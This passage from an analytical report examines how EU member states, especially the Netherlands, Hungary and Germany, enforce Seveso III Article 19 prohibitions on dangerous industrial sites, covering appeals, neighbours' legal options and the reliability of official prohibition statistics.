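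The likely explanation is that a category 2 violation concerns one inadequate measure, while the ban concerns the operator's measures taken together, at least for the part of the site in question. The strategy supports this reading because it allows several violations to add up to clearly inadequate measures even if none would be enough alone. Still, it would be better to use different words for the two. If an inspector writes "clearly inadequate" in a report and then allows six months for repairs, the authority's position will be harder to defend if the plant explodes before the deadline.

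### Immediate threats

When people are in serious danger, a labour inspector can orally order work to stop or forbid it to start. The written decision follows as soon as possible. The company may resume only after it has taken adequate measures, which can be emergency measures. The environmental authority can also act at once, but through a formal order.

These cases are uncommon. *Staat van de Veiligheid Seveso-bedrijven 2024* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025) gives the following national violation numbers.

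| Year | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 178 | 580 | 761 |
| 2021 | 9 | 220 | 523 | 752 |
| 2022 | 6 | 162 | 518 | 686 |
| 2023 | 6 | 183 | 654 | 843 |
| 2024 | 10 | 115 | 784 | 909 |

The ten immediate threats in 2024 occurred at eight companies. In every case the regulator or the company acted at once and removed the threat. The ministry does not separate the regulators' interventions from the companies' own, and it had no enforcement data for that year, so the monitor does not show how many of the ten led to a formal order.

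The rise from six to ten is too small to show that Dutch sites became more dangerous. The fall in category 2 violations is larger, but it came with a rise in category 3. Sites may have improved, or inspectors may have begun to grade similar faults less severely, and the table doesn't show which. Inspectors also check only selected subjects at each visit, so the totals depend partly on which subjects they choose.

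### How long a company has for repairs

The strategy sets no fixed deadlines outside category 1, because the sites and their faults vary too much. The regulator must choose the shortest period reasonably possible, based on the risk.

If even the fastest repair would leave an unacceptable risk in the meantime, the operator must either stop the activity or arrange temporary protection immediately. For example, a storage company that needs four months to replace a foam system for fighting tank fires might bring in mobile fire engines. The regulator then sets one deadline for the temporary protection and another for the new system.

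After the deadline, inspectors always check whether the company has complied. An uncorrected fault does not move into a higher category just because it has lasted longer, since delay does not necessarily make it an immediate threat. But the regulator can raise the penalty or choose a stricter measure. This sensibly separates the technical judgement about danger from the decision about how to deal with a stubborn company.

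Follow-up can be slow. Of the 761 violations that inspectors found in 2020, companies had resolved 28% by 1 March 2021. Enforcement was in progress for 61% and had not started for the remaining 11%. BRZO+ points out that companies may already have corrected some of the open violations and been waiting for an inspection to confirm it. Some inspections had also taken place only in November and December.

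If a company corrects a violation but later commits a similar one, the regulator skips the first response and applies the measures for an uncorrected violation. This rule applies for five years after a category 2 or 3 violation and for ten years after a category 1 violation. The Labour Authority can also warn a company that it will stop work preventively after another similar violation within five years.

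### From several faults to a ban

Several violations can together justify a ban even if each is too minor to do so alone, and regulators may count violations from earlier inspections. At a chemical works, for example, inspectors might find untested alarms one year, overdue pipe inspections the next, and poorly trained operators in the third. If the combined risk is high enough, the regulator moves one step up the scale of sanctions, which can go as far as an operating ban.

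If a company keeps breaking the rules, regulators can carry out a joint inspection or investigation designed for the site, meet with management, inform the foreign head office, or put the company on a list for closer supervision. Under the strategy, revoking the environmental permit is a last resort, expected to be proportionate only in isolated cases.

The Belgian respondent's description of prohibition as "more strategy-driven than deficiency-driven" fits this part of the Dutch approach well, because a company's record helps determine when regulators escalate. It does not fit category 1, where one failed safeguard can be enough to stop work even at a company with an excellent record. Good behaviour may affect which sanction a regulator chooses, but not how serious the violation is.

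That is closer to Article 19 than the Belgian practice is, but it does not match exactly, because a single serious fault in category 2 may also require a ban. A regulator that always waited for more faults would apply the strategy too cautiously.

### Repair and punishment

Dutch regulators can combine an order to correct a violation with a fine or a criminal report. If a company has run a pump for weeks with a disabled safety switch, regulators can order it to repair the switch and also file a criminal report for the risk to its workers during that time.

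Criminal enforcement is more likely if the violation caused serious danger, injury or environmental damage, or if the company profited from it, obstructed inspectors, repeated an earlier offence, or knowingly risked breaking the rules. A company cannot receive both an administrative fine and a criminal penalty for the same conduct.

When the Labour Authority orders a company to obey the operating ban, it must also draw up a criminal report and send it to a branch of the public prosecution service that handles environmental and economic crime. This may be partly because the Labour Authority cannot fine a company for breaking this ban, although it can for most other Seveso violations. The environmental authority has more choice, and for a category 2 violation the strategy does not require it to seek any punishment.

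Few cases seem to reach prosecution. In 2020 the Dutch prosecution service received seven criminal reports about violations at Seveso sites in earlier years. But a prosecution can affect managers personally. In 2021 the Dutch respondent mentioned a recent case in which a court had fined a company, its director and its safety manager for not taking enough measures. Prosecutors elsewhere may be more reluctant. A respondent in Italy said that prosecutors there usually prefer to let the Seveso authority judge whether safety measures are adequate, because judges and lawyers find such questions difficult.

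A regulator may depart from the prescribed response, but it must explain why in the enforcement decision. An official who wants to send a warning letter where the strategy prescribes a penalty order, for example, must give written reasons, which can be consulted if something goes wrong. The regulator must act on a violation except in special circumstances, such as force majeure or a concrete prospect that the activity will soon become legal.

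### When the company stops by itself

A regulator that announces a ban may never have to impose it. The Dutch respondent told Domján that no prohibition had been "successfully implemented", because three companies had stopped the relevant activity themselves after hearing that a ban was coming. Two companies also went to court. Finland similarly reported that after accidents, companies often decide not to restart until they know the process is safe.

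A company has good reasons to stop before the regulator issues a formal ban. It can shut the process down in an orderly way and tell customers that it has paused for maintenance. It may also avoid a penalty order and the criminal report that can come with one. The regulator benefits because the dangerous activity stops without a formal ban to defend, which matters when the evidence is technical and might not persuade a court.

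A company that stops voluntarily can restart when it likes. Dutch law reduces this problem because the statutory ban applies even without an order, so a company that restarts with clearly inadequate measures breaks the law immediately. The regulator can also impose a penalty order to prevent a corrected violation from recurring. In countries where a prohibition applies only once an authority issues it, officials would be wise to get the conditions for restarting in writing.

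Voluntary stops also leave little trace. A country that records only formal orders could report no prohibitions in a year when several plants shut down because a ban was a credible threat. The lack of orders therefore does not show that the power was useless, but it makes the power harder to study, and neighbours may never learn how close a plant came to a ban.

### Why officials hesitate, and why they should not wait too long

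Stopping a plant can be expensive within hours. In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2014), the liberal member of parliament Remco Dijkstra described a company in the port of Rotterdam that had to stop after a neighbour complained about a smell. Six ships lay at the quay for a day, and he put the damage at many hundreds of thousands of euros. He doubted that this was proportionate, since nobody's life was in immediate danger. His example concerned nuisance, so it is little help in judging whether a ban under the Seveso rules is worth its cost, but delaying the ships would have cost just as much if the company had stopped because of an imminent explosion risk.

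Liesbeth van Tongeren, of the green party GroenLinks, pointed out that an authority may face a very large claim if a court later decides that a closure was not justified. She argued that this was why authorities made "safety deals" with companies instead of closing them. She wanted a company to lose the benefit of the doubt after its third major violation, with the part concerned closed until the company could show that it was safe.

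The proposal is less radical than it sounds, because Article 5 already puts the burden of proof on the operator. The change is that the plant would be shut while the parties argued. But a fixed number of violations is a crude test, because three major violations over twenty years at a large refinery may be less worrying than two in a month at a small warehouse.

One of Van Tongeren's examples was Odfjell, whose tank terminal in Rotterdam stopped operating in July 2012 under pressure from regulators, after years of safety failings. She claimed that Odfjell had taken up all the inspection capacity in Rotterdam, so other companies knew they were unlikely to be visited and let their own standards slip. This is a politician's account, and coverage is high now. In 2024 inspectors visited 115 of the 116 upper-tier sites in the region that includes Rotterdam. But delay could plausibly have this effect,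 because a site that regulators supervise intensively for years, without either fixing its problems or shutting it down, takes up inspectors whom other sites need.

Regulators also face legal pressure to act. According to the strategy, they may share responsibility for the damage from an accident if they were not demonstrably aware of safety-critical faults and did not act forcefully and quickly enough. An authority therefore cannot protect itself by remaining unaware of faults. In support, Provincie Drenthe cites a Supreme Court case about the company CMI, a 2012 Breda district court judgment about the Moerdijk chemical company Chemie-Pack, and the Dutch Safety Board's reports on Odfjell.

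These references show that Dutch regulators take the risk seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how often an authority has to pay. For CMI, the strategy cites an advisory opinion for the Supreme Court, not the judgment. The Safety Board investigates what went wrong and does not award damages. The strategy also gives no amounts.

A government that avoids a claim for wrongful closure may still have to pay for the clean-up if the operator goes bankrupt. Van Tongeren cited the contaminated water left by the Chemie-Pack disaster and the polluted site of Thermphos, a chemical company in Zeeland, where she expected the province to bear the cost.

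Liability for inaction may still be too weak to balance the fear of closing a plant wrongly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a stoppage would cost an operator €10 million, and leaving the plant running carries a 2% chance of an accident costing €600 million. The expected damage from the accident is €12 million, so stopping the plant is better for society. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance a court would make the authority repay the full cost of the stoppage, and that the authority would have to pay a tenth of the damage after an accident.

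| Decision | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the plant | €10 million | €2 million |
| Let it run | €12 million | €1.2 million |

An authority concerned only with its own budget would let the plant run. A company with good lawyers would soon claim compensation for a wrongful stoppage, whereas an accident would probably not happen while the same officials were in office.

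A published strategy can correct some of this imbalance. An authority that follows it can show a court that it treated the company like any other, which should make an order easier to defend. Inaction also stops being the safe choice for the official responsible, because the authority would have to explain why it ignored its own policy.

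## Appeals against prohibition orders

Article 19 gives operators a right to appeal against a prohibition order, so an authority that closes a plant may have to defend its decision in court or before a higher authority. The Directive sets no standard of review. An operator can challenge an order on four main grounds: the authority has not proved the facts, the facts do not meet the legal threshold, a milder measure would have been enough, or the authority has not given proper reasons.

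### What an appeal tests

A Hungarian order from July 2026 shows how an authority can prepare for all four. Hajdú-Bihar Vármegyei Kormányhivatal's *Tevékenység végzésének megtiltása, tűzvédelmi bírság kiszabása és kötelezés* (2026) bans all activity at the Debrecen plant of Semcorp, a Chinese maker of battery separator film. The order rests on fire-safety law, not the Seveso rules, but an appeal would raise much the same questions.

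The facts are hard to dispute. The plant's own logbook showed that one of the two diesel sprinkler pumps had not worked since 13 January 2025, and inspectors found it switched off. On a later night visit, they found tubes carrying fresh air to an oxygen sensor and an acetone sensor. The fresh air distorted the readings, so the sensors could have reacted too late to an explosive atmosphere.

The threshold for a ban is more open to argument. The authority may ban an activity if a breach of the fire rules directly endangers life, physical safety or property. Production had already stopped under a separate environmental order, and Semcorp said the tanks and pipes no longer held any acetone. It could therefore argue that nobody was in direct danger. The authority reasoned that a fire could still burn the building down because the sprinklers were unreliable.

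Semcorp could also argue that closing the coating building, where the sensors were, would have been enough. But the authority had used each building's permits to show that the whole site depended on the same two pumps. It also cited a rule for each fault and limited the ban to the time the company needs to prove that the sprinklers and sensors work, so an operator could hardly argue that such an order is unclear.

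Under Article 19, a fine cannot replace a prohibition once the authority has shown a serious deficiency, so an operator who wants a milder measure can only argue about how much of the site must stop operating. The operator's burden of proof under Article 5 also helps the authority, but courts do not seem to let the authority rely on that burden alone, as the Dutch cases on overfill protection showed.

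### Whether the plant stays shut during the appeal

Appeals can be slow. Of the two Dutch companies that went to court over a ban, one lost after several years and the other withdrew its case, according to Domján. A plant that loses €100,000 a day under a ban would lose €36.5 million in a year of litigation, so whether it can operate during the appeal may matter more to the operator than the final judgment.

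In Hungary, a lawsuit does not suspend an order unless a law provides otherwise. Semcorp had 30 days to sue and could ask the court to suspend the ban. To succeed, it would have to explain in detail why it needed immediate protection, attach supporting documents and show that the facts it relied on were plausible. Hajdú-Bihar Vármegyei Kormányhivatal also declared the order immediately enforceable because of the danger to life.

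In Britain, too, a prohibition notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal directs otherwise, under section 24 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. But in Germany, an appeal suspends the order by default under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. The authority can order immediate enforcement if it explains in writing why this is necessary, and the operator can then ask the court to restore the suspension. An authority that has found a plant's safety measures clearly inadequate should find that explanation easy to write, so the practical difference is probably small.

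A judge usually has to decide on interim relief before hearing all the evidence, and therefore considers how strong each side's case appears and what harm a wrong decision would do. Several Hungarian rulings about Bige Holding, a fertiliser and chemicals group, illustrate this. In June, apparently of 2019, the disaster-management authority suspended operations at the group's fertiliser, cryolite and sulphuric acid plants. The authority's spokesman said the fertiliser plant, in Szolnok, had failed to meet the conditions for safe operation, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Bige to shut down Hungary's only artificial fertilizer plant*. Press reports put the maximum length of the suspension at 90 days. An operator without interim relief gains very little from winning a lawsuit that takes longer than that.

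A court in Debrecen deferred the suspension of the fertiliser plant while the lawsuit continued, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Court allows Bige's artificial fertilizer unit to resume operations*. The journal's *Production restarts at Bige Holding cryolite plant* reports that the cryolite plant, which employs about 250 people, restarted after a ruling by the Budapest Municipal Court. The court held that neither the authority's decision nor its files established a safety or environmental risk, and that closure could cause significant losses for the owner and staff. The sulphuric acid plant stayed shut because the court had not yet ruled on it.

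The Debrecen ruling did not settle whether the suspension was lawful. The Budapest ruling may have been interim as well, since the court gave weight to the losses. Together, the rulings show that much can depend on what is in the authority's files when a judge first reads them.

The owner, László Bige, called the suspension an "oligarchic mafia attack" and hinted that somebody was trying to get hold of his factory. The press reports contain no evidence for this. But someone could be tempted to use the power to close a plant against a rival or critic, and an independent court is an operator's main protection against that.

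Honest mistakes can be just as expensive. On 24 June 2026 the county office suspended Semcorp's operations under environmental law because they departed from the plant's licence and polluted the environment, according to *Operation of Chinese battery plant in Debrecen suspended over serious environmental concerns* (Telex, 2026). Four months later the plant was still shut. *Nagyon zavaros körülmények mellett áll már négy hónapja a debreceni Semcorp gyár* (Székely, 2026) reports that by then it seemed the first sample might have been wrong, because no later test had confirmed that emissions exceeded the limit. Customers who have found another supplier in the meantime may not return, whatever a court eventually decides.

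That is a strong argument for a quick hearing, but a weaker one for letting every plant run until judgment. Even if the sample was wrong, Semcorp's sprinkler pump would still need repair, and the harm from an explosion during an appeal is irreparable too. It makes sense to keep the order in force by default and let a judge suspend it within days if the authority's evidence looks weak.

### The appeals in the 2021 survey

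Domján's survey describes several appeals without naming the companies. In one Hungarian case, inspectors at a fertiliser plant noticed a smell and found dead birds around a process tank that was leaking hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. They had the equipment shut down safely and prohibited its use until the operator had corrected the fault. The operator challenged the prohibition in court and lost.

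Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court also upheld the permit revocation there. After an accident at a high-risk site, the authority had inspected the site and told the operator to apply for a revision of its operating permit, and it revoked the permit at the end of that revision. In Croatia, the petrochemical operator that had started operating without an approved safety report appealed to the environment ministry, which rejected the appeal.

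Authorities were less successful in three other cases. In one, the Hungarian authority wanted to close an entire ageing plant by revoking its permit. It argued that the plant had seriously deteriorated and that the operator lacked the staff and equipment to run it safely. The court annulled the decision for insufficient proof.

In Bulgaria, the Supreme Administrative Court annulled most of a modified operating permit because the authority had not given reasons for the new conditions or made clear what criteria it had used. The court left some conditions in place, including a reduction in the explosives stored in the site's warehouses. The appeal concerned permit conditions rather than a closure, but a court could annul a prohibition order for the same reason.

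In the Italian case, a regional administrative court suspended an authority's decision in 2019 because the company showed that it had already started the required work, despite being in financial crisis. Domján does not record how the case ended. Starting the work would not necessarily have made the site safe, so the ruling is hard to assess without knowing what danger remained.

Bige Holding may be the company in one or both of the Hungarian cases, since it made fertiliser and a court found the evidence against one of its plants inadequate. The match is doubtful, however, because the survey describes an attempt to revoke a permit, whereas the authority suspended operations at Bige's plants. The Hungarian respondent also knew of only one case in which a court had changed the authority's decision and the plant had kept running, while Bige won at least two rulings.

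The authorities tended to win when they could cite a specific event, such as a leak, an accident or a start without approval. The Hungarian authority lost when it relied on a plant's general decline. One explanation is that a judge can verify a leaking tank from photographs and measurements, but has to infer "serious ageing" from many smaller facts. Another is that judges scrutinise an order more closely when it closes a whole plant. The Bulgarian revocation counts against the second explanation because it ended an operating permit and was still upheld, although the accident must have helped the authority's case.

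Six cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since the authorities chose them. Officials may prefer to report their clearest wins, and may mainly remember the losses that frustrated them most. The survey also describes each case in a few lines, from the authority's side, so a loss caused by a badly drafted order could look like the result of a judge misunderstanding the chemistry.

### Why judges find these cases hard

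Regulators mostly blame the courts' difficulties with Seveso on the subject itself. The Italian explanation was that arguments about how a company carries out its safety measures have no clear boundaries. The Dutch respondent who described the difficulties added that they have positive as well as negative aspects.

After an incident, German authorities usually prohibit the use of the affected installation, which is often only part of the plant, until the operator has taken technical measures to prevent another accident. The German respondent reported that this works "nearly perfect" without going to court.

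Because authorities are reluctant to rely on a lack of competence, the record of appeals is less informative than it looks. If they bring only the cases they can prove with measurements, few judges will rule on orders based on well-documented management failures, and it will remain unclear whether such orders would stand.

An authority facing a plant in general decline could base its prohibition order on separate findings. It might measure the wall thickness of each corroded vessel, count the shifts that ran without a qualified supervisor, and list the repairs the operator had promised but not made. If the court rejected one finding, the others could still support an order against the units concerned. Documenting each finding takes longer than declaring the whole plant unfit, so an authority that finds an immediate danger should not wait to complete the list.

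### Whether neighbours can force a closure

All these appeals came from operators who wanted to keep their plants running. Article 23 of the Directive, on access to justice, offers little help to a neighbour who thinks the authority should have closed a plant. It lets people seek review when the authority has refused or ignored their requests for information. It also lets the public concerned, including qualifying environmental organisations, seek review in cases about new establishments, significant modifications, and new developments near establishments. Neither provision covers an authority's failure to prohibit the operation of an existing plant.

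The Seveso III Directive gives neighbours some rights they can use to build a case. They can request the safety report and other information the authority holds, subject to exceptions such as commercial secrecy, and can go to court if the authority refuses. They can then submit a serious complaint, which obliges the authority to inspect. If the inspectors record a serious deficiency and the authority still does nothing, it no longer has discretion, and a national court willing to hear the neighbours would have a clear breach of duty to rule on. Without such a finding, a court would be more likely to order the authority to investigate properly than to order it to close the plant.

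National law mainly determines whether a court will hear a challenge to an authority's inaction. In Germany, for example, claimants normally have to show that the inaction may infringe their own rights, which is easier for a family living beside the plant than for one across the city.

*Case Law of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Squintani, 2020) discusses an October 2019 judgment on the Nitrates Directive, which limits water pollution from farming. The CJEU held that people directly affected by polluted groundwater could demand further measures from the authorities. A neighbour could use this judgment to argue that Article 19 protects people in the same way. However, a judge would have much more to decide under Article 19, because its test, "seriously deficient", is not a numerical limit like the one in the nitrates rules.

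*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-626/22* (2024) arose from a lawsuit that residents near the steelworks in Taranto, Italy, brought against the companies involved instead of the authority. The EU court held that the plant must stop operating if it seriously and significantly endangers the environment and human health, and left the Italian court to decide whether it did. The ruling makes a similar claim under Seveso easier to imagine but does not create one, because it rests on the Industrial Emissions Directive.

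For now, neighbours often have more success challenging a permit. In Hungary, a Debrecen resident challenged the hazard-management permit for a battery factory that the Chinese company CATL was building. The Kúria, the country's supreme court, found that the authority had broken the rules on informing the public and overturned a lower court ruling that had upheld the permit, according to XpatLoop's *Top Court Revokes Battery Factory Permit of Chinese Investor in Hungary* (2023).

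Local groups also went to court over Samsung SDI's battery factory in Göd, near Budapest. Atlatszo reports that, at one organisation's request, a court suspended the factory's environmental permit until it had decided the case, because using the permit would cause significant harm to citizens. Neighbours as well as operators can therefore obtain interim relief. After nearly two years of litigation, a court annulled all the factory's environmental operating permits, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian court orders shutdown of Samsung battery plant after civil lawsuit*.

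Even after the neighbours had won on the permit, the local association said that the authorities still had to order the factory to stop. Atlatszo's *battery industry* reports that the factory's emission points were still operating afterwards, and quotes the energy minister as disagreeing with the court.

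## How often operation is prohibited

Authorities in the EU prohibited operation at 30 establishments from June 2015 to the end of 2018, and at 67 from 2019 to 2022. Both totals come from the reports that member states send to the European Commission every four years. The Commission published the country figures for the earlier period in *Gennemførelsen og den effektive anvendelse af direktiv 2020/18/EU* (2021) and those for the later period in *La mise en œuvre et le fonctionnement efficace de la directive 2012/18/EU* (2025).

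| Member state | Establishments in 2022 | Prohibitions 2015–2018 | Prohibitions 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 61 | 1 | 17 |
| Hungary | 255 | 1 | 16 |
| Italy | 985 | 2 | 13 |
| Netherlands | 384 | 6 | 12 |
| Romania | 263 | 0 | 3 |
| Germany | 3,857 | 10 | 2 |
| Lithuania | 45 | 0 | 2 |
| Austria | 163 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 857 | 0 | 1 |
| Bulgaria | 199 | 5 | 0 |
| Belgium | 394 | 1 | 0 |
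| Denmark | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Finland | 321 | 1 | 0 |
| Poland | 429 | 1 | 0 |
| Portugal | 183 | 1 | 0 |
| France | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Eleven others | 1,243 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11,059 | 30 | 67 |

The 2015–2018 figures also cover the United Kingdom, then still a member, which reported no prohibitions at its 885 establishments.

The 30 establishments were 0.25% of the 11,776 that the Directive covered in 2018, and the 67 were 0.6% of those it covered in 2022. Because the earlier period was five months shorter, annual rates are a fairer comparison. The annual rate roughly doubled, from about 0.7 prohibitions per 1,000 establishments in 2015–2018 to about 1.5 in 2019–2022.

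That increase came from Latvia, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands. They account for 58 of the 67 prohibitions (87%) but only 15% of the establishments. They had reported 10 prohibitions in 2015–2018. In the rest of the EU, the number fell from 20 to 9.

Latvia's figure is the most unusual. Taken literally, it means that the authorities stopped more than a quarter of the country's Seveso sites within four years, after stopping one in the previous period. The European Commission does not explain the increase. Germany has a third of all establishments but reported only two prohibitions. The EU total would have been about 6 if every member state had matched the German rate, and about 346 if every member state had matched the Dutch rate. Twelve of the 27 member states, including France, reported no prohibitions in either period.

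Prohibitions are also a very small part of enforcement, at least on paper. For 2015–2018, member states reported 8,207 coercive measures:

- 30 prohibitions
- 143 administrative sanctions
- 749 penalties
- 7,285 other measures

However, the Netherlands and Romania together reported 93% of these measures. Romania's 3,586 measures averaged almost 14 per establishment and included no prohibitions. Germany reported only 14 measures, 10 of which were prohibitions. Countries clearly used the term "coercive measure" differently, so the ratio of one prohibition to about 270 other measures is weak evidence of how authorities choose between them.

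### What the member states counted

Both sets of figures come from a questionnaire in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014). Member states had to report the number of establishments for which authorities had prohibited "use or bringing into use". Article 19 also covers a single installation, a storage facility or any part of these, but the question did not mention them.

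If inspectors close one leaking tank at a refinery, a ministry could report one prohibition, because part of the establishment had to stop, or none, because the refinery kept running. Lithuania's respondent to the 2021 survey told Domján that the country's numbers referred to particular pieces of hazardous equipment. Some countries may therefore be counting closures of whole establishments while others count shutdowns of single pieces of equipment.

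The question on other coercive measures was worded worse. It called for the number of "other types" of measure, so a careful official might have counted the kinds of measure used instead of how often authorities used them. Its examples again included prohibition of use, and a statistical breakdown was optional. These flaws may explain part of the gap between the thousands reported by Romania and the 14 reported by Germany.

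BMU's *Bericht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gemäß Artikel 21 Absätze 2 und 5* (2019) lists four of Germany's ten prohibitions in 2015–2018 in Lower Saxony, two in Brandenburg, and one each in Bavaria, Hesse, Saxony and Thuringia. The 2023 report of the same title, from BMUV (the same federal environment ministry, renamed), lists one in Bavaria and one in Lower Saxony for 2019–2022, along with seven fines and five other measures. North Rhine-Westphalia, which has more than 600 establishments, reported no prohibitions in either period.

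The ministry does not say what was wrong at any of these sites, how long they were shut or whether each order covered the whole site. The only detail it gives is that the site in Saxony stopped being covered by the accident rules in June 2018.

In both reports, the ministry also says that after an accident, authorities may order an installation to stay out of service until an expert has checked it, or agree on this with the operator. It gives no count of these shutdowns. The shutdowns probably explain why the German respondent told Domján that there had been "many" prohibitions, when the official reports record twelve in seven and a half years. If the official figures omit such cases, they greatly understate how often German authorities keep dangerous equipment out of service.

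The Dutch respondent said that companies had always stopped before a prohibition took effect, yet the official total for the two periods is 18 prohibitions. The official count may include announced bans, or work that labour inspectors stopped on the spot. The respondent may also not have known about every regulator's cases.

The survey counted 38 prohibitions in the previous five years, excluding Germany, which answered "many". This count cannot be reconciled with the official figures because the survey's five years overlap both reporting periods, and it covered Norway, whose three cases are not in the EU totals, but not France or Spain. Two of the three Norwegian operators corrected their faults to the authorities' satisfaction, and the third closed after a long dispute over the order.

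The figures probably also omit stops ordered under other laws. If the French ministry does not count a prefect's suspension under the Environmental Code as a prohibition under Article 19, France's figure of zero does not show how many dangerous plants prefects have stopped. The British zero is doubtful for a similar reason, since inspectors there can also serve ordinary prohibition notices under health and safety law.

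The figures may include orders that did not last, because the 2014 form had no question about appeals. For example, Hungary's 16 prohibitions may include those on the Bige Holding plants that courts soon allowed to restart. Voluntary shutdowns are not necessarily recorded anywhere.

The official count probably understates how often safety concerns shut down part of a Seveso site. It can omit partial closures, stops under other laws and voluntary stops, and these are likely to be more common than orders that a court suspends. The count may be more accurate for formal prohibitions under Article 19, but nobody can check this without the individual cases.

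### Inspections and accidents

The European Commission's country figures for 2019–2022 do not show more prohibitions in countries where inspectors visit more often, although more visits might uncover more grounds for prohibition.

| Member state | Upper-tier sites inspected at least yearly | Lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years | Prohibitions per 100 establishments |
|---|---|---|---|
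| Latvia | 100% | 93% | 27.9 |
| Hungary | 100% | 100% | 6.3 |
| Netherlands | 100% | 100% | 3.1 |
| Italy | 22% | 96% | 1.3 |
| Germany | 43% | 81% | 0.05 |
| France | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A shortage of visits cannot explain why France reported no prohibitions. It inspected its sites as often as Hungary and the Netherlands did, and Italy reported 13 prohibitions while visiting about a fifth of its upper-tier sites every year. Visit frequency is a crude measure, since it does not show how long inspectors stayed or what they examined. Italy and Germany also set many of their intervals by a systematic appraisal of the hazards, so the sites they visited most often may have been the worst ones.

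Accident figures are even harder to connect with prohibitions. The EU's accident database lists 62 major accidents for 2019–2022, close to the 67 prohibitions in the same period, but this is a coincidence. Including near misses, the number of events in the database fell from 149 in 2015–2018 to 87 in 2019–2022, while prohibitions rose from 30 to 67. These trends alone do not show that closing plants prevented accidents.

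There are several reasons not to attribute the fall in accidents to prohibitions. Only the earlier accident figures include the United Kingdom. Reports for recent years were still arriving, and the database had only 9 events for 2022, compared with 29 for 2021. The pandemic reduced inspections in several countries and may have changed how much some plants produced. Most of the prohibitions were in four countries with a small share of the sites, so they could hardly have caused a large fall across the EU.

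Accidents also lead to prohibitions. Respondents told Domján of 13 prohibitions that followed an accident, again in addition to Germany's "many". A country with more accidents might therefore have more prohibitions, even if each prohibition made its plants safer.

Any effect of prohibitions on the number of major accidents would in any case be too small to detect. With 62 major accidents at about 11,000 establishments over four years, an average site had a 0.14% chance of one in any year. If the 67 sites with prohibitions were twenty times as dangerous as the average, they would together have had about two major accidents a year without intervention. Preventing both would have been well worth doing, but the reduction would not stand out in annual totals that ranged from 6 to 24.

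Some of the published statistics are also inconsistent. The European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) gives 22 major accidents a year for 2019–2022 in its conclusions, but the 62 major accidents average only 15.5 a year. The higher figure fits only if near misses are included. The Commission also puts the increase in establishments since 2018 at 168, although its own totals differ by 223. That error suggests that nobody checked the figures very closely, but it hardly affects the prohibition rates.

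### Why there are so few

The numbers may be low because the threat of prohibition works. The voluntary stops in the Netherlands and Finland fit this explanation. Germany's environment ministry writes in both of its reports that cooperation with operators usually works so well that sanctions are the exception.

The German figures partly support this. At the end of 2018, 826 establishments, or 23%, were not keeping the required safety information available to the public and up to date. The ministry pressed the federal states, which pressed the operators, and the number fell to 105 in the next report. The number of upper-tier sites with an outdated safety report fell from 137 to 58. Authorities evidently achieved most of these improvements without closing any establishments.

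But putting a page of safety information on a website costs very little. An operator that needs a new €5 million fire-fighting system has a much stronger reason to delay. The improvement also does not show that operators feared closure, since they may have been more worried about a fine or have forgotten the duty until somebody reminded them.

The threat of prohibition can be credible even if prohibitions are rare. Very few sites may have corroded tanks, but an operator that does have them could still face a high chance of prohibition once inspectors find the corrosion. No member state publishes the share of seriously deficient sites that authorities stop from operating, which would show how high that chance is.

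Authorities may instead be reluctant to prohibit operation. The Belgian respondent treated prohibition as a last resort, and the Swedish respondent wrote that authorities there very rarely use it. Sweden has 400 establishments and reported no prohibitions in either period. In Germany, eight upper-tier sites had no safety report in 2015–2018, in addition to the 137 with an outdated one. Some of those operators still had time to comply, but authorities could have used their optional power to prohibit many of the others from operating. They issued ten prohibitions on all grounds combined.

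That restraint was probably sensible, because experts were in short supply and a late report does not necessarily mean a dangerous plant. The same restraint would be more worrying for serious deficiencies, where Article 19 requires authorities to prohibit operation. Romanian officials may have held back in such cases until they had written criteria to rely on. Romania reported no prohibitions for 2015–2018, despite its thousands of other measures, and three for 2019–2022, the period in which it adopted the criteria. But three cases are very few, and the totals do not show whether they came before or after the criteria.

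Prohibitions may be rare because few sites are bad enough to close. Most have a permit, all are subject to inspection, and their operators lose a great deal if a tank explodes. Even in the Netherlands, which has one of the higher prohibition rates, inspectors found only 18 immediate threats of a major accident in 2020–2022. But they also recorded 560 violations in the next category down. If one in ten of those had been serious enough for Article 19, there would have been 56 cases for prohibition in three years, compared with the 12 prohibitions reported over four years.

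Good safety at most plants probably explains much of the low total, but it cannot explain the differences between countries. The Dutch rate was sixty times the German one, and at the Dutch rate France would have had about 41 prohibitions. French and German plants are very unlikely to be that much safer than Dutch ones, so most of the gap must come from how authorities enforce the rules or how ministries count. The restraint officials described in the survey suggests that enforcement explains part of the gap, but the disagreement over the German and Dutch numbers shows that counting could explain a lot of it too.

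Better evidence would not be very difficult to collect. The European Commission already organises joint visits by inspectors from different member states. It could give the same anonymised inspection findings to inspectors from, say, ten countries and ask each whether the plant should stop operating. If German and Dutch inspectors gave similar answers but their authorities then acted differently, this would suggest that some authorities hold back after the inspection. If the inspectors disagreed about whether the plant should stop, the vague threshold would be the more likely cause.

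To test whether the threat of closure works, authorities would have to record every prohibition they announced, every stop that followed, including voluntary ones, and how soon the operator made the repairs. If operators who were threatened with closure repaired similar faults much faster than those given only a deadline, the threat probably helped. The comparison would need care, because authorities presumably threaten closure in the worst cases, where repairs may take longest.

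Investigators could also check, for each of the 62 major accidents, whether inspectors had already recorded a serious fault that the operator had not corrected. Many such cases would be strong evidence that authorities had held back from prohibiting operation. If there were hardly any, either the plants had looked sound or the inspectors had missed the fault, and a greater willingness to prohibit operation would not have helped.

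### The new reporting form

Member states must report the next figures, for 2023–2026, by 30 September 2027. They must use a new form, which *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113* (2025) introduced to make the answers more accurate and comparable. The form applies from 1 January 2027. The European Commission published each of its last two summaries about two years after the member states' deadline, so the EU-wide count may not appear until 2029.

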